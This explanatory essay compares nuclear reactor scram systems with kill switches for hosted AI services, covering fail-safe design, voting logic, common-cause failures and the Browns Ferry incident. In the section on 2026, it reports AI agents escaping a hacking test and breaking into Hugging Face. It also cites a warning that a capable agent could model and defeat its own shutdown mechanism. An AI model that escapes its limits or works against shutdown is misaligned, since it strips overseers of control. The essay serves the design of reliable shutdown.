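# Emergency shutdown in nuclear reactors and in hosted AI services

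## What an emergency shutdown has to do

An emergency shutdown system stops a dangerous process when the ordinary controls are too slow or no longer work. Nuclear reactors have had one since the first reactor ran in Chicago in 1942, so engineers have had more than eighty years to learn how such systems fail. Large AI models, which run in data centers and answer users over a network, have no agreed equivalent, though the idea of an "AI kill switch" reached draft legislation in 2026. Reactor shutdown systems are an obvious place to look for a design, but reactors and AI models differ in ways that affect how each should stop.

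### The reactor

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can break apart, releasing heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape or are absorbed by other materials, and some split more nuclei. Physicists write *k* for the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. At *k* = 1, each fission leads to one more and the power holds steady. Above 1, the power grows with each generation, and below 1, the chain reaction dies away. Water carries off the heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine.

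Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, such as boron or cadmium. Pushing them into the core lowers *k*, and pulling them out raises it. A scram, also called a reactor trip, puts them all in at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Scram* defines it as the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of the rods, either automatically or manually by the operator. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, all the rods are usually in the core within two to four seconds, according to the reference article *SCRAM*.

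Power then drops almost at once, but not to zero, because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons are released late, as fragments of split nuclei decay. This decay also keeps heating the fuel. Just after a scram that follows a long run at steady power, a reactor still produces about 7 percent of its former heat, so the fuel still needs cooling.

### The hosted AI service

A hosted AI service is an AI model that people use over a network and that runs on servers controlled by its developer or a cloud company. The model's weights are the billions of numbers, produced by training, that determine how it responds. They are stored as files and do nothing until an inference server, a computer with specialized chips, loads them and computes replies to requests. A popular model runs as many copies at once, on a large number of servers in several data centers, so unplugging one machine would not shut down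 the service.

Each request arrives at a gateway, which checks that the sender has a valid account and passes the request to a server with room for it. Engineers configure and command the servers through software called the control plane. They use it to load a new version of a model, add or remove servers, and change the gateway's rules. A well-built service can keep answering users for some time while its control plane is down. This is usually useful, but in an emergency the service could keep running when engineers need to stop it, because an order to stop would normally travel through the control plane.

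Many customers buy access from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of from the developer. The cloud company resells the model through its own gateway and accounts, often on its own servers. If the developer closes its gateway, the cloud companies' gateways may stay open.

An AI agent also includes a program that repeatedly calls the model and carries out its output, for example by running code or sending e-mail. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, points out that a model's output becomes an action only through such a program. The program may run on a customer's computer. In that case, stopping the model cuts off new instructions to the program but does not undo anything the program has already started.

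### Two ways to fail

Any shutdown system can fail in two ways. It can fail to act when there is danger, which is called a failure on demand, or act when there is none, which is called a spurious trip. Engineers usually express failure on demand as a probability per demand and spurious trips as a number per year. The different units reflect the fact that everyone notices a spurious trip, while a fault that would cause a failure on demand can go unnoticed for years until a test or a real emergency exposes it.

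In reactors, the standard case of failure on demand is the "anticipated transient without scram", in which a disturbance the designers had planned for occurs and the scram system does not work. The NRC's *Anticipated transient without scram (ATWS)* places it among the worst-case accidents that often prompt the agency to regulate. A spurious trip is far less frightening, but it takes a power station off the grid unnecessarily.

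The stop button on an escalator shows the tradeoff between the two failures. Early in the morning of February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and got caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders went past him for more than twenty minutes and that none of them pressed the marked button. A transit employee finally stopped the machine, and the man died ten days later. A shutdown system that relies on a person, as this one did, fails on demand when nobody acts.

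Needless stops also do harm, because stopping an escalator suddenly can injure its riders. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicizing its stop buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Making a button more conspicuous speeds up rescues but also invites more pranks. Boston's authority ran a campaign about the buttons after the death at Davis, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider that July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. That single rescue is weak evidence that publicity helps.

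Engineers face the same choice when they set the threshold for an automatic shutdown. A temperature trip set close to the normal operating temperature catches real faults earlier but also reacts to more harmless fluctuations. Setting it further away leads to fewer false alarms but more late or missed stops. This tradeoff holds for a given set of instruments, though better sensors, or voting logic across several sensors, can sometimes reduce both kinds of error.

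Designers can also reduce the harm a needless stop does, which lets them set the system to trip more readily. For ordinary halts, some escalators have a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually so that riders don't pitch forward. An AI service might similarly send requests to an older or weaker fallback model when the main one stops.

### What happens when the switch itself breaks

A shutdown system can lose power or lose contact with the machine it is meant to stop. Its designers have to decide in advance what should happen then, so they need to identify a safe state, the condition a system should enter when something goes wrong. For a train, this means standing still with the brakes on, and for a reactor, it means having the control rods in and the fuel cooled. An airliner at cruising altitude can't easily reach a safe state, which is one reason it has more than one engine.

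A fail-safe system reaches its safe state without help when it loses power, a signal or a part. On trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so they come on if a hose splits. Many reactors hang their control rods from electromagnets, and if the current fails for any reason, gravity drops the rods into the core. The Chicago reactor had a cruder backup, a control rod hung on a rope, with the physicist Norman Hilberry standing ready to cut it with an axe. This was fail-safe if the rope snapped, because the rod would fall, but not if Hilberry fainted. Chemical plants mostly follow the electromagnet principle, though Perez notes that this is industry habit and the technical standard does not require it.

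Nobody has settled what the safe state of a hosted AI service is. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that automatic circuit breakers for AI should default to disconnection if the breaker itself is compromised. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez observes that such rules seldom give enough detail to show what counts as one. Disconnection makes sense where the model is the source of danger, but it is less obviously safe when a hospital depends on the model or an agent is halfway through moving a database.

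Software engineers have three standard ways to handle a check that stops working. Suppose a gateway queries a separate service every few seconds for permission to run a model, and the replies stop.

- A gateway that *fails closed* refuses all requests until the replies resume.
- A gateway that *fails open* serves requests as if permission had arrived.
- A gateway that *holds its last state* carries on under the last instruction it received, whether that was to run or to stop.

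The choice determines what kind of failure a fault on the line will produce. Failing closed makes the stop hard to defeat, since cutting the line also stops the model, but any fault on the line causes a spurious trip for every user behind that gateway. Failing open keeps the service up during a fault, but anyone who cuts the line disables the switch. Holding the last state keeps a stopped model stopped when the line goes dead. On an ordinary day, though, the last instruction was to run, so if a stop order never gets through, this option protects no better than failing open.

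Some proposals apply the strict option broadly. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building a keep-alive signal into every data-center chip. A chip would operate only if it received a message every minute. This would make it fail-safe in the reactor sense, but it would also stop whenever a fault at the sender interrupted the messages.

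### Why the question became practical in 2026

Emergency shutdown of AI became a practical matter with two events in the summer of 2026. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the AI company Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers on June 12 to comply with a US export-control directive. In July, about seven hundred OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Perez points out that neither response relied on rules made for AI, since the first followed from export controls and Hugging Face's own defenses ended the break-in.

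Rules of that kind are still scarce. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. Hall reported that the bill was still in committee in mid-September. Some proposals would also let government officials order a shutdown, according to *AI Kill Switches* (2026), an explainer for policymakers by Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues. Software firms are already building shutdown tools. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that targets the resources AI agents need.

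Writers on AI have borrowed from the nuclear field for years, but mostly from its diplomacy and law. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, which fall into four groups: the early governance of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Shutdown engineering is not a category, and even the group on domestic regulation deals with oversight agencies, risk thresholds, liability and incident reporting. The review may exaggerate this gap somewhat, because Hatz searched for terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" and left out works that make no recommendations for governance or risk reduction.

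Hatz argues that the analogy supplies concepts and warnings even where the two technologies differ greatly. That argument does not justify copying a piece of engineering, which works only if the two systems are alike in the part being copied. The writers who come closest to discussing shutdown design say little about reactors. Gruetzemacher lists scram systems, stock-market trading halts and automatic disconnection on power grids as examples of one general principle. Perez draws on escalators, chemical plants and railways, and Ji and colleagues cite refineries and chemical plants.

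The last step in stopping a model, disconnecting the machines it runs on, is simple. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down AI systems that are confined to data centers. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, told Hall that for a local switch "you literally unplug a cable". But unplugging the machines in one data center leaves copies of the model running in others, and unplugging them in every data center also shuts down whatever else runs on them.

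A fail-safe switch may cause new outages, because a fault in the switch itself triggers a shutdown. When a broken wire trips a reactor, other power stations can usually make up the loss, but the customers of an AI model may have no substitute.

Operators must be able to trust the shutdown path, which is everything that has to work between the decision to stop and the actual stop. In a reactor, control rods can jam and relays can wear out, but they have no aims of their own. Perez warns that a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat that mechanism.

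Someone must be able to operate the shutdown switch without the developer's internal systems. During an incident, those systems may be down, or an intruder or the model itself may control them.

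## How a reactor protection system works, from sensor to control rod

A reactor protection system consists of the sensors, electronics and circuit breakers that detect a dangerous condition and scram the reactor. Designs differ between manufacturers. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text, describes the one in Westinghouse's pressurized water reactors down to individual relays. In these plants, water passes through the core at about 2,235 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at around 300 °C. A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of steam, controls the pressure with heaters and cold-water sprays.

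### One trip, step by step

If the plant removes heat more slowly than the core produces it, the water warms and expands. This compresses the steam in the pressurizer, and the pressure rises. Four sensors measure the pressure, each feeding its own channel.

In each channel, the sensor's signal goes to a bistable, an electronic switch with an adjustable threshold called the setpoint. Below the setpoint, the bistable puts out a steady voltage. When the pressure reaches the setpoint of 2,385 psi, the voltage drops to zero.

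Each bistable feeds two relays, one in each of two duplicate sets of logic circuits, train A and train B. Each relay is a switch that stays closed only while current flows through its coil, so both open when they lose voltage. One open relay in a train does not trip the reactor, because current can still cross the train by other routes. The high-pressure trip requires two out of four channels, so the train's output current stops only when a second channel also reaches its setpoint.

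Until then, that current feeds a coil in a reactor trip breaker, a large switch on the power line to the control rods. The coil holds a latch that restrains a spring. When the current stops, the latch moves and the spring opens the breaker. Train A opens one breaker and train B opens another. The two breakers are on the same line, one after the other, so opening either one cuts the power to every rod.

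The rods move in clusters, typically 40 to 60 clusters according to the *Westinghouse RPS System Description*. A grooved shaft rises from each cluster, and magnetic coils press latches into the grooves to hold it up. When a breaker opens, the magnetic field fades, the latches release, and the cluster falls into the core under its own weight. Water trapped in the narrow lower end of the guide tubes cushions the last part of the fall.

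The whole sequence takes a few seconds, mostly for measuring and for the rods to fall. Accident analyses for Westinghouse plants typically allow about two seconds from when the pressure crosses its limit to when the rods are released. For neutron flux, the stream of neutrons reaching detectors outside the core, they allow about half a second, because flux follows power almost instantly and the detectors respond fast. Within those allowances, the relays need a few hundredths of a second, and the breaker and the magnetic latches need somewhat over a tenth of a second each. The rods then take about two seconds to fall. According to the NRC manual, response times measured in startup tests at several plants were shorter than those in the safety analyses.

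Pressure is one of about sixteen quantities or conditions that can trip a Westinghouse reactor. The *System Description* gives the voting rule and purpose of each, including these:

| Signal | Agreement needed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| High neutron flux, full-power setting | 2 of 4 sensors | Limits the reactor's power |
| High pressurizer pressure | 2 of 4 sensors | Protects the vessel and pipes that contain the coolant |
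| Low pressurizer pressure | 2 of 4 sensors | Keeps a layer of steam from insulating the fuel |
| Low coolant flow | 2 of 3 sensors in any one cooling loop | Keeps enough water moving past the fuel |
| Turbine trip | 2 of 3 oil-pressure sensors, or all 4 steam valves shut | Stops the core when its heat has nowhere to go |

The signals overlap on purpose. If the rods start to withdraw by mistake, for example, the power and the coolant's temperature and pressure all rise. A designer who has misjudged one of these effects can still rely on another. The turbine signal differs from the rest because it detects an event that will cause trouble in the core a little later, which lets the system respond early.

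Some trips are useful only at low power. During startup, the flux trip has a second, lower setting at 25 percent of full power, which would keep the plant from reaching full power if it stayed active. Operators may block it once two of the four channels read above 10 percent. When three of the four fall below 10 percent again, the trip turns back on automatically. Under IEEE 603, the main industry standard for these systems, this happens without operator action, so it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to do it.

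### De-energize to trip

Throughout the chain from bistable to rod, a loss of current is the signal to stop, an arrangement engineers call de-energize to trip. A cut wire, a blown fuse or a dead power supply therefore has the same effect as a real alarm in that part of the circuit. According to the NRC manual, loss of input power is the most likely way for the protection system to fail, so the designers made that failure push the reactor toward shutdown.

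The same de-energize-to-trip arrangement could easily cause many needless shutdowns. Westinghouse limits them by giving each channel its own power source. When one source fails, its channel casts a single vote for a trip, and the reactor keeps running with three working channels, any one of which can supply the second vote needed for a trip. A broken wire therefore doesn't always stop the plant, but faults late in the chain still do, because a single breaker coil that loses its supply drops all the rods.

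The principle does not protect against every dangerous fault. A pressure sensor can freeze at a normal reading, a relay's contacts can weld together, and a breaker can jam shut, all without any loss of power. The plant relies on its other channels and its second breaker to cover these faults. Westinghouse breakers also have a second coil, the shunt trip, which works the opposite way. A trip signal sends current into it, and the current forces the breaker open. The two coils back each other up, but neither can open a breaker whose moving parts have seized.

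De-energizing is the right choice only where losing power produces the right result. The protection system also starts emergency pumps and moves valves after an accident, and its output relays need current to do this. A pump can't run without electricity, and starting one needlessly can upset a healthy plant. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) therefore sets the safe state by function. Trip functions should normally fail in the tripped state, while many emergency functions should leave the equipment as it is when they fail.

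### Rods that rise instead of falling

A boiling water reactor makes its steam inside the reactor vessel, and the equipment that dries the steam sits above the fuel, so the control rods have to enter from below, against gravity.

Each rod has its own piston and its own accumulator, a tank in which compressed nitrogen keeps water at very high pressure. While the reactor runs, electrically powered pilot valves maintain the air pressure that holds a pair of scram valves shut. A trip cuts power to the pilot valves. The air escapes, the scram valves open, and water from the accumulator drives the piston and rod upward in about three seconds. A mechanical latch then keeps the rod from sliding back out.

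Losing either the current or the air starts a scram, so the signal is as fail-safe as in a pressurized water reactor. Inserting the rods is less fail-safe, because it uses energy that the plant must have stored beforehand, whereas the rods in a pressurized water reactor fall by gravity. The accumulators that store this energy can leak. If one fails, the reactor's own water can push the rod in at full pressure, but not at low pressure. A drain volume also has to stay empty to receive the water from above the pistons. Operators therefore have to monitor the accumulators and the drain volume as well as the electronics.

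### Where to put the setpoint

The plant must trip before it reaches a dangerous condition, and its instruments are inexact and take time to respond. Engineers set the trip point by working backward from the damage they want to prevent. For pressure, they start with the strength of the coolant system. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual* gives a design pressure of 2,500 psi absolute and a limit 10 percent higher, or about 2,735 psi above atmospheric pressure. The trip at 2,385 psi is 350 psi below that limit and 150 psi above normal operating pressure.

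Part of the 350 psi between the setpoint and the limit covers delay. If the pressure is climbing at 50 psi per second and the rods take two seconds to release, the pressure will rise another 100 psi before they start to fall. Analysts simulate each accident assuming that the trip comes late and at a pessimistic value, called the analytical limit, and check that the plant stays within its safety limits.

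The rest covers error in the instruments. The setpoint has to lie far enough below the analytical limit that a channel reading too low will still trip in time:

setpoint ≤ analytical limit − allowance for error

Westinghouse analyses commonly assume that high neutron flux trips the reactor at 118 percent of full power. The actual setpoint is 109 percent, which leaves 9 points for error. The Westinghouse setpoint method divides such an allowance among its sources, with separate shares for the sensor and for the rack of electronics that processes its signal. It combines independent errors as the square root of the sum of their squares, because they rarely all reach their worst values in the same direction at once. Errors of 3, 2 and 1 percent combine to about 3.7 percent this way, compared with 6 percent if simply added. The smaller total lets the plant set its trip closer to the limit and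 have fewer false alarms. This method works only if the errors are independent. If hot steam from a broken pipe makes every sensor read low, engineers must add those errors in full.

Instruments also drift between calibrations. An unofficial study copy of the rules for the Salem plant in New Jersey, Salem Study System's *TS 3/4.3 — Instrumentation*, lists an "allowable value" beside each setpoint. For high flux it is 110 percent, so a channel that trips at 109.5 percent has drifted but is still acceptable, while one that trips at 111 percent is not. A cruder flux instrument used for startup has a setpoint of 25 percent and an allowable value of 38.5 percent.

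Milder measures can take effect before the flux reaches 109 percent. At 103 percent on any one channel, an interlock stops the control rods from moving further out, whether an operator or the automatic controls gave the command. One channel is enough to trigger this block because a mistaken block causes little disruption. A full trip requires two channels because it takes the station off the grid.

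### The design rules and what each one prevents

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, made the basic rules part of US licensing regulations in 1971 as the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. Criteria 20 to 25 and 29 cover the protection system. IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets more detailed requirements.

Criterion 20 requires the system to start automatically. An operator could not reliably notice a fast rise in power, understand it and press a switch within a second or two.

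Criterion 21 contains the single-failure criterion, which protects against a part breaking by chance when the plant needs it. No single failure may cause the loss of the protection function. Reviewers assume that the accident destroys whatever it can be predicted to destroy, and that equipment not built to survive the accident fails if its failure would make matters worse. They also count any fault that testing cannot detect as already present. The system must still work after one additional random failure.

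Four channels offer little protection if one fire can burn through all their cables. Criterion 22 requires the channels to be independent, and the Westinghouse design gives each one its own sensors, cable trays, wall penetrations, equipment racks and power supplies. A short circuit in one channel can't feed stray voltage into another, because any signal between them has to cross an isolation device. In computer-based systems, bad data from one channel could also disrupt another, so IEEE 603 reviews check that communications between channels can't let this happen.

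#### Keeping protection apart from control

A plant also has ordinary control systems, which continuously adjust the rods, pumps and heaters. Sharing instruments between the control and protection systems is cheaper, and plants do this to some extent, but one fault can then both cause an accident and hide it. If a shared pressure sensor reads too low, the control system turns on the heaters, which raises the real pressure, and the protection channel on the same sensor does not detect the rise.

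Criterion 24 limits connections between the protection and control systems. In the Westinghouse design, a copy of the signal passes to the control side through an isolation amplifier, and no signal returns. A short circuit or stray voltage on the control side therefore does not affect the protection side. If the shared sensor causes a problem, the design must also survive a second, unrelated failure. This helps explain why there are four pressure channels. If one gives a false reading and another is broken, two remain, which is the number needed for a trip.

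The *PBAPS UFSAR* (2019), the safety report for the Peach Bottom boiling water reactors in Pennsylvania, makes the same distinction in its equipment list. It puts the rod controls, the feedwater controls and the plant computer under "power generation systems" and the protection system under safety.

The trip breakers add another safeguard because they sit on the line that supplies electricity to the rod control system. Once a breaker opens, the rod controls have no power to hold the rods up, whatever the state of their own circuits, so the protection system doesn't depend on the control system responding to a command. Criterion 25 covers the case in which the rod controls themselves cause the problem, for example by pulling rods out by accident, and requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits anyway.

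#### Finishing the job

A scram begins to correct the condition that triggered it. As the rods enter the core, power and pressure fall, and the bistables may return to normal before the rods reach the bottom. If the magnets regained their current then, they could catch some rods partway down. IEEE 603 therefore requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun. A "seal-in" circuit usually ensures this by holding the trip after the original signal has cleared.

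The NRC's guidance for computer-based systems extends the idea to power failures. A computer that restarts after power returns must not automatically move equipment out of its safe position. Operators have to do that, following a procedure.

#### The manual switch

Operators in a Westinghouse control room can trip the reactor by hand with either of two switches. The NRC manual describes the switches as independent of the automatic trip circuitry, so a fault in a bistable or the voting logic can't disable them. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* recommends that a manual trip depend on "a minimum of equipment", because each added part can fail. It also recommends that no single failure, even in equipment shared by the manual and automatic systems, prevent both from tripping the reactor.

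The automatic and manual routes must share some parts. In the Westinghouse design, both end at the same two breakers, so the manual switch can bypass faulty logic but can't shut down the reactor if both breakers jam. Plants have backup shutdown systems for that case, such as pumps that inject boron into the water. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report* describes an advanced boiling water reactor, designed for a site in Texas, with four divisions of automatic sensors and logic but only two of manual scram. The manual side is simpler because it needs no sensors or voting.

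#### How reliable the result is

Criterion 29 requires an "extremely high probability" that the protection system will work but does not give a number. NRC staff do not accept a calculated probability alone as proof. They judge a design mainly by whether it follows rules like those above.

Risk studies of two Westinghouse plants still give an idea of what the rules achieve. At Surry, in Virginia, failures of the protection system accounted for 6.3 percent of the calculated risk of core damage. If the system never worked, that risk would be 1,300 times as high. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that the system fails about 5 times in 100,000 demands. The figures for Sequoyah, in Tennessee, are 1.3 percent and 450 times, which imply about 3 failures in 100,000. These are rough model estimates, and their accuracy depends on the assumptions made about failures that affect several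 channels at once.

#### Rules for software

The rules were developed for relays, which plants are now replacing with computers. Relays wear out at random, so when one fails, the matching relay in the next channel will probably still work. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and identical programs in four channels contain the same mistake. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adopting a newer edition of IEEE 603 that explicitly requires addressing such common causes of failure. The 1991 edition, which US rules still referred to at the time of the proposal, has no equivalent clause.

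Regulators are also making changes easier. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that draft guidance from November would remove wording that plant owners had read as ruling out digital replacements of protection systems under the simpler upgrade process. A much larger proposal from July would let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria without an exemption, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC presents this as flexibility for new types of reactor, but it could also weaken the criteria as a common minimum, depending on what applicants must show instead.

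### The physical facts behind the design

A scram in a pressurized water reactor depends on gravity, a known set of rods, and a known safe direction to move them. A hosted AI service has at best a partial substitute for each.

Gravity needs no maintenance, and no operator or intruder can switch it off. The closest equivalent for an AI model is the loss of electrical power, since a server without power stops computing and loses the copy of the weights in its working memory. The hardware is therefore already de-energize to trip, but data centers have batteries and generators to keep servers running through a power failure. Software has no equivalent of gravity to stop a program. A withdrawn permission takes effect only if some other piece of code checks for it and acts. Even a lease, a permission that expires unless someone renews it, needs working code and a clock to enforce the expiry. A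 software stop is thus more like the shutdown of a boiling water reactor, where the signal can be fail-safe but the equipment that carries out the stop must still work.

A reactor has few control rods, each in a fixed location, and instruments show the position of each one. Every rod that enters absorbs neutrons from the core as a whole, so the reactor can shut down even if some rods stick. *Fault Trees*, a reliability model of the Westinghouse system, counts the rods as failed only if ten or more rod clusters do not drop. By contrast, the number of copies of an AI model changes with demand, some may run at cloud companies, and a thief may have copied the weights. Shutting down an AI model also lacks the reactor's tolerance for partial failure, because if engineers stop 47 copies out of 50, the service has less capacity but each remaining copy is as capable as before.

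Inserting the control rods is the safe response in practically every emergency that a pressurized water reactor's designers consider. This depends on the reactor's design. At Chernobyl, the rods had graphite sections that briefly increased the reaction in part of the core as they went in. Because inserting the rods is safe in a pressurized water reactor, engineers can design the protection system so that any broken wire moves it toward inserting them. For an AI service, whether stopping is safe depends on what the model is doing and who relies on it. Much of the software that runs these services is also set by default to keep them running. Cluster managers such as Kubernetes, which run programs across many servers, start a replacement when a copy stops unexpectedly, so engineers who want a model to stay off must change that instruction as well as stop the copies.

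## Voting, false trips and failures that hit every channel

Coincidence logic sets how many channels must demand a trip before a reactor shuts down. If one sensor crossing its setpoint were enough, every broken wire would shut the reactor down, and if all the sensors had to cross theirs, a single frozen sensor could keep it running through an accident. Designers can therefore require a number in between. The probabilities are easy to calculate when channels fail independently, but in practice most of the remaining risk in a reactor protection system comes from causes that disable several channels at once.

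### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a system has *n* channels and trips when at least *k* of them signal a trip. (This *k* is unrelated to the neutron ratio *k*.) Each channel has a probability *p* of failing to signal in a real emergency and a probability *q* of signaling a trip when nothing is wrong.

The system fails on demand when fewer than *k* channels respond, so at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them must have failed. The chance that one particular group of *j* channels fails while the rest work is *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*). The number of such groups is C(*n*, *j*), the number of ways to choose *j* things from *n*. Adding up every case that is bad enough gives:

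failure on demand = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), for *j* from *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*

A spurious trip needs at least *k* false demands at once:

spurious trip = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *q*^*j* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *j*), for *j* from *k* to *n*

Take the two-out-of-four rule with *p* and *q* both at 0.01. Three or four channels must fail to block a trip, and there are four ways to pick three:

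4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

Two false demands are enough for a spurious trip, and there are six possible pairs:

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006

The same method gives the other rules:

| Channels needed to trip | Failure on demand | Spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
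| 2 of 4 | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |

With two channels, a designer can reduce failures on demand only by accepting more spurious trips, or the reverse. A third channel makes both much less likely than they are with a single channel. A fourth cuts failures on demand by another factor of 75 but doubles the spurious trips, because more pairs of channels can go wrong together.

The fourth channel also helps with maintenance. Technicians working on a channel must leave it either tripped, which counts as a constant vote to stop, or bypassed, which removes its vote. Tripping one of the four channels leaves a one-out-of-three rule and raises the chance of a spurious trip from 0.0006 to 0.03. Bypassing it leaves a two-out-of-three rule, under which the chances of a spurious trip and of a failure to trip are both 0.0003. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998), an analysis of Westinghouse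 protection systems for the NRC, reports that the agency approved bypassing for Westinghouse plants in 1986.

### When one cause disables every channel

These figures assume that the channels fail independently. Separate cables and power supplies make shared failures less likely, but the channels still contain the same model of part, and the same crew usually maintains them from the same instructions. A mistake in the part's design, the instructions or the crew's work can disable several channels together, which is called a common-cause failure.

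The simplest way to include such failures is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from causes that strike every channel at once, while the rest remain independent. The system then fails in two ways:

failure on demand ≈ β*p* + (the independent formula, with (1 − β)*p* in place of *p*)

If β is 5 percent and *p* is still 0.01, the common part is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The independent part for two out of four adds only about 0.000003, so the total is still close to 0.0005, about 127 times the earlier figure.

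Under the same assumption, a two-out-of-three system fails with probability 0.0008, so adding a fourth channel makes the system only about one and a half times better, not 75 times better as it had seemed. Even a hundred channels could not bring the probability of failure below 0.0005. To go lower, the designer has to make each channel more reliable or find and remove the shared causes.

Common causes also produce false trips. If 5 percent of false demands affect every channel, the chance of a false trip under the two-out-of-four rule rises from 0.0006 to about 0.001.

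The beta-factor model is crude because it treats every shared cause as disabling all the channels. A bad batch of parts might disable two channels and leave the others working. Eide and colleagues used a more detailed method, the alpha-factor model, which separately estimates how often two, three or four similar parts fail together. In their results, shared failures were generally 0.2 to 4 percent as likely as the failure of a single part. The 5 percent in the example is therefore a little pessimistic for these plants.

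### Reliability in service

A working protection system fails too rarely for anyone to measure its reliability directly. Eide and colleagues found no complete failure in 1,845 unplanned trips at Westinghouse reactors from 1984 to 1995, which is compatible with a very wide range of true failure probabilities. A standard statistical method that counts zero failures as half a failure gives a probability of about 27 in 100,000 per demand. Counting 3,262 routine tests as demands too lowers this to about 10 in 100,000. Both estimates mostly reflect how few demands there were.

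They therefore built a fault tree, a model that combines the failure rates of individual parts, because they had far more data on the parts. It gave a probability of 2.2 failures in 100,000 demands, with a plausible range from 0.6 to 5.7. This is close to the figures implied by the risk studies of Surry and Sequoyah. Common-cause failures account for about 95 percent of the estimated probability.

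The largest single item is a pair of circuit cards, one in each train, that pass the trip signal to the breakers. Each card has about a 3.4 in 10,000 chance of failing when needed. If the two failed independently, both would fail about once in 10 million demands. Based on the study's figures, both would fail from a single cause about once in 100,000 demands. In 1989, maintenance work damaged both cards at one plant while it was shut down. Staff found the fault before the reactor went back to power, and the card's design has since changed.

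When the model includes a manual scram by an operator, the probability falls by about three quarters, to 5.5 in a million, mainly because the manual signal doesn't pass through the two cards.

NRC's *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* estimates 5.8 failures per million demands for General Electric's boiling water reactors over the same period. Independent failures account for less than 0.1 percent of that. The most serious event in the data occurred in 1984, when unsuitable seating material affected all of one plant's scram pilot valves, which release the air and let the rods move. A manual scram helps less in these reactors because it works through the same pilot valves. It cuts the total by about 55 percent.

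Data on false trips are harder to interpret. The industry usually counts unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours (hours with the chain reaction running), which is about a year's operation at 80 percent availability. The Westinghouse record of 1,845 trips in 543.7 reactor-years comes to about 2.7 per 7,000 hours. This is an upper limit on the rate of false trips, because many of these scrams were responses to real disturbances. If scrams were needed at that rate and failed with the probability from the fault tree, a reactor would run for about 13,000 years on average between failed scrams.

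Such a long interval may be an overestimate. Both studies begin in 1984, so they leave out the failures at Browns Ferry in 1980 and Salem in 1983. A fault tree also includes only the causes that its builders thought of or found in their data.

### Browns Ferry, 1980: no room for the water

On June 28, 1980, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama, were shutting down for maintenance. At about 35 percent power they scrammed the reactor by hand, a routine step. NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980) reports that 76 of the 185 control rods did not fully insert, though all but one of those on the west side did. After a second manual scram 59 rods were still partly out, and after a third, 47. A fourth scram, an automatic one, inserted the rest about 15 minutes after the first attempt.

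During a scram at Browns Ferry, the electronics worked and the valves opened, but the rods on the east side of the core stopped partway. The water that the pistons pushed out flowed into two sets of pipes, one for each side of the core. Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, concluded that the east-side pipes were already nearly full, which left the pistons there without enough room to push out their water.

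Designers had foreseen this danger and installed four float switches in a tank on the west side to scram the reactor before the pipes became too full. Water from the east side had to reach the tank through about 150 feet of two-inch pipe that dropped only 19 inches over that distance. The tank's drain could empty it faster than the pipe could fill it. The east side could therefore fill up while the tank stayed nearly dry, and none of the four redundant switches would trip.

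Lanik reconstructed the water level from indirect evidence. After earlier scrams, discharged water had taken 42 to 54 seconds to set off the tank's switches. This time it took 19 seconds, which is consistent with the east pipes already being full, so that new water immediately pushed old water toward the tank. About 18 gallons and then 10 could have drained between attempts, and these amounts roughly matched how far the rods moved on the next try.

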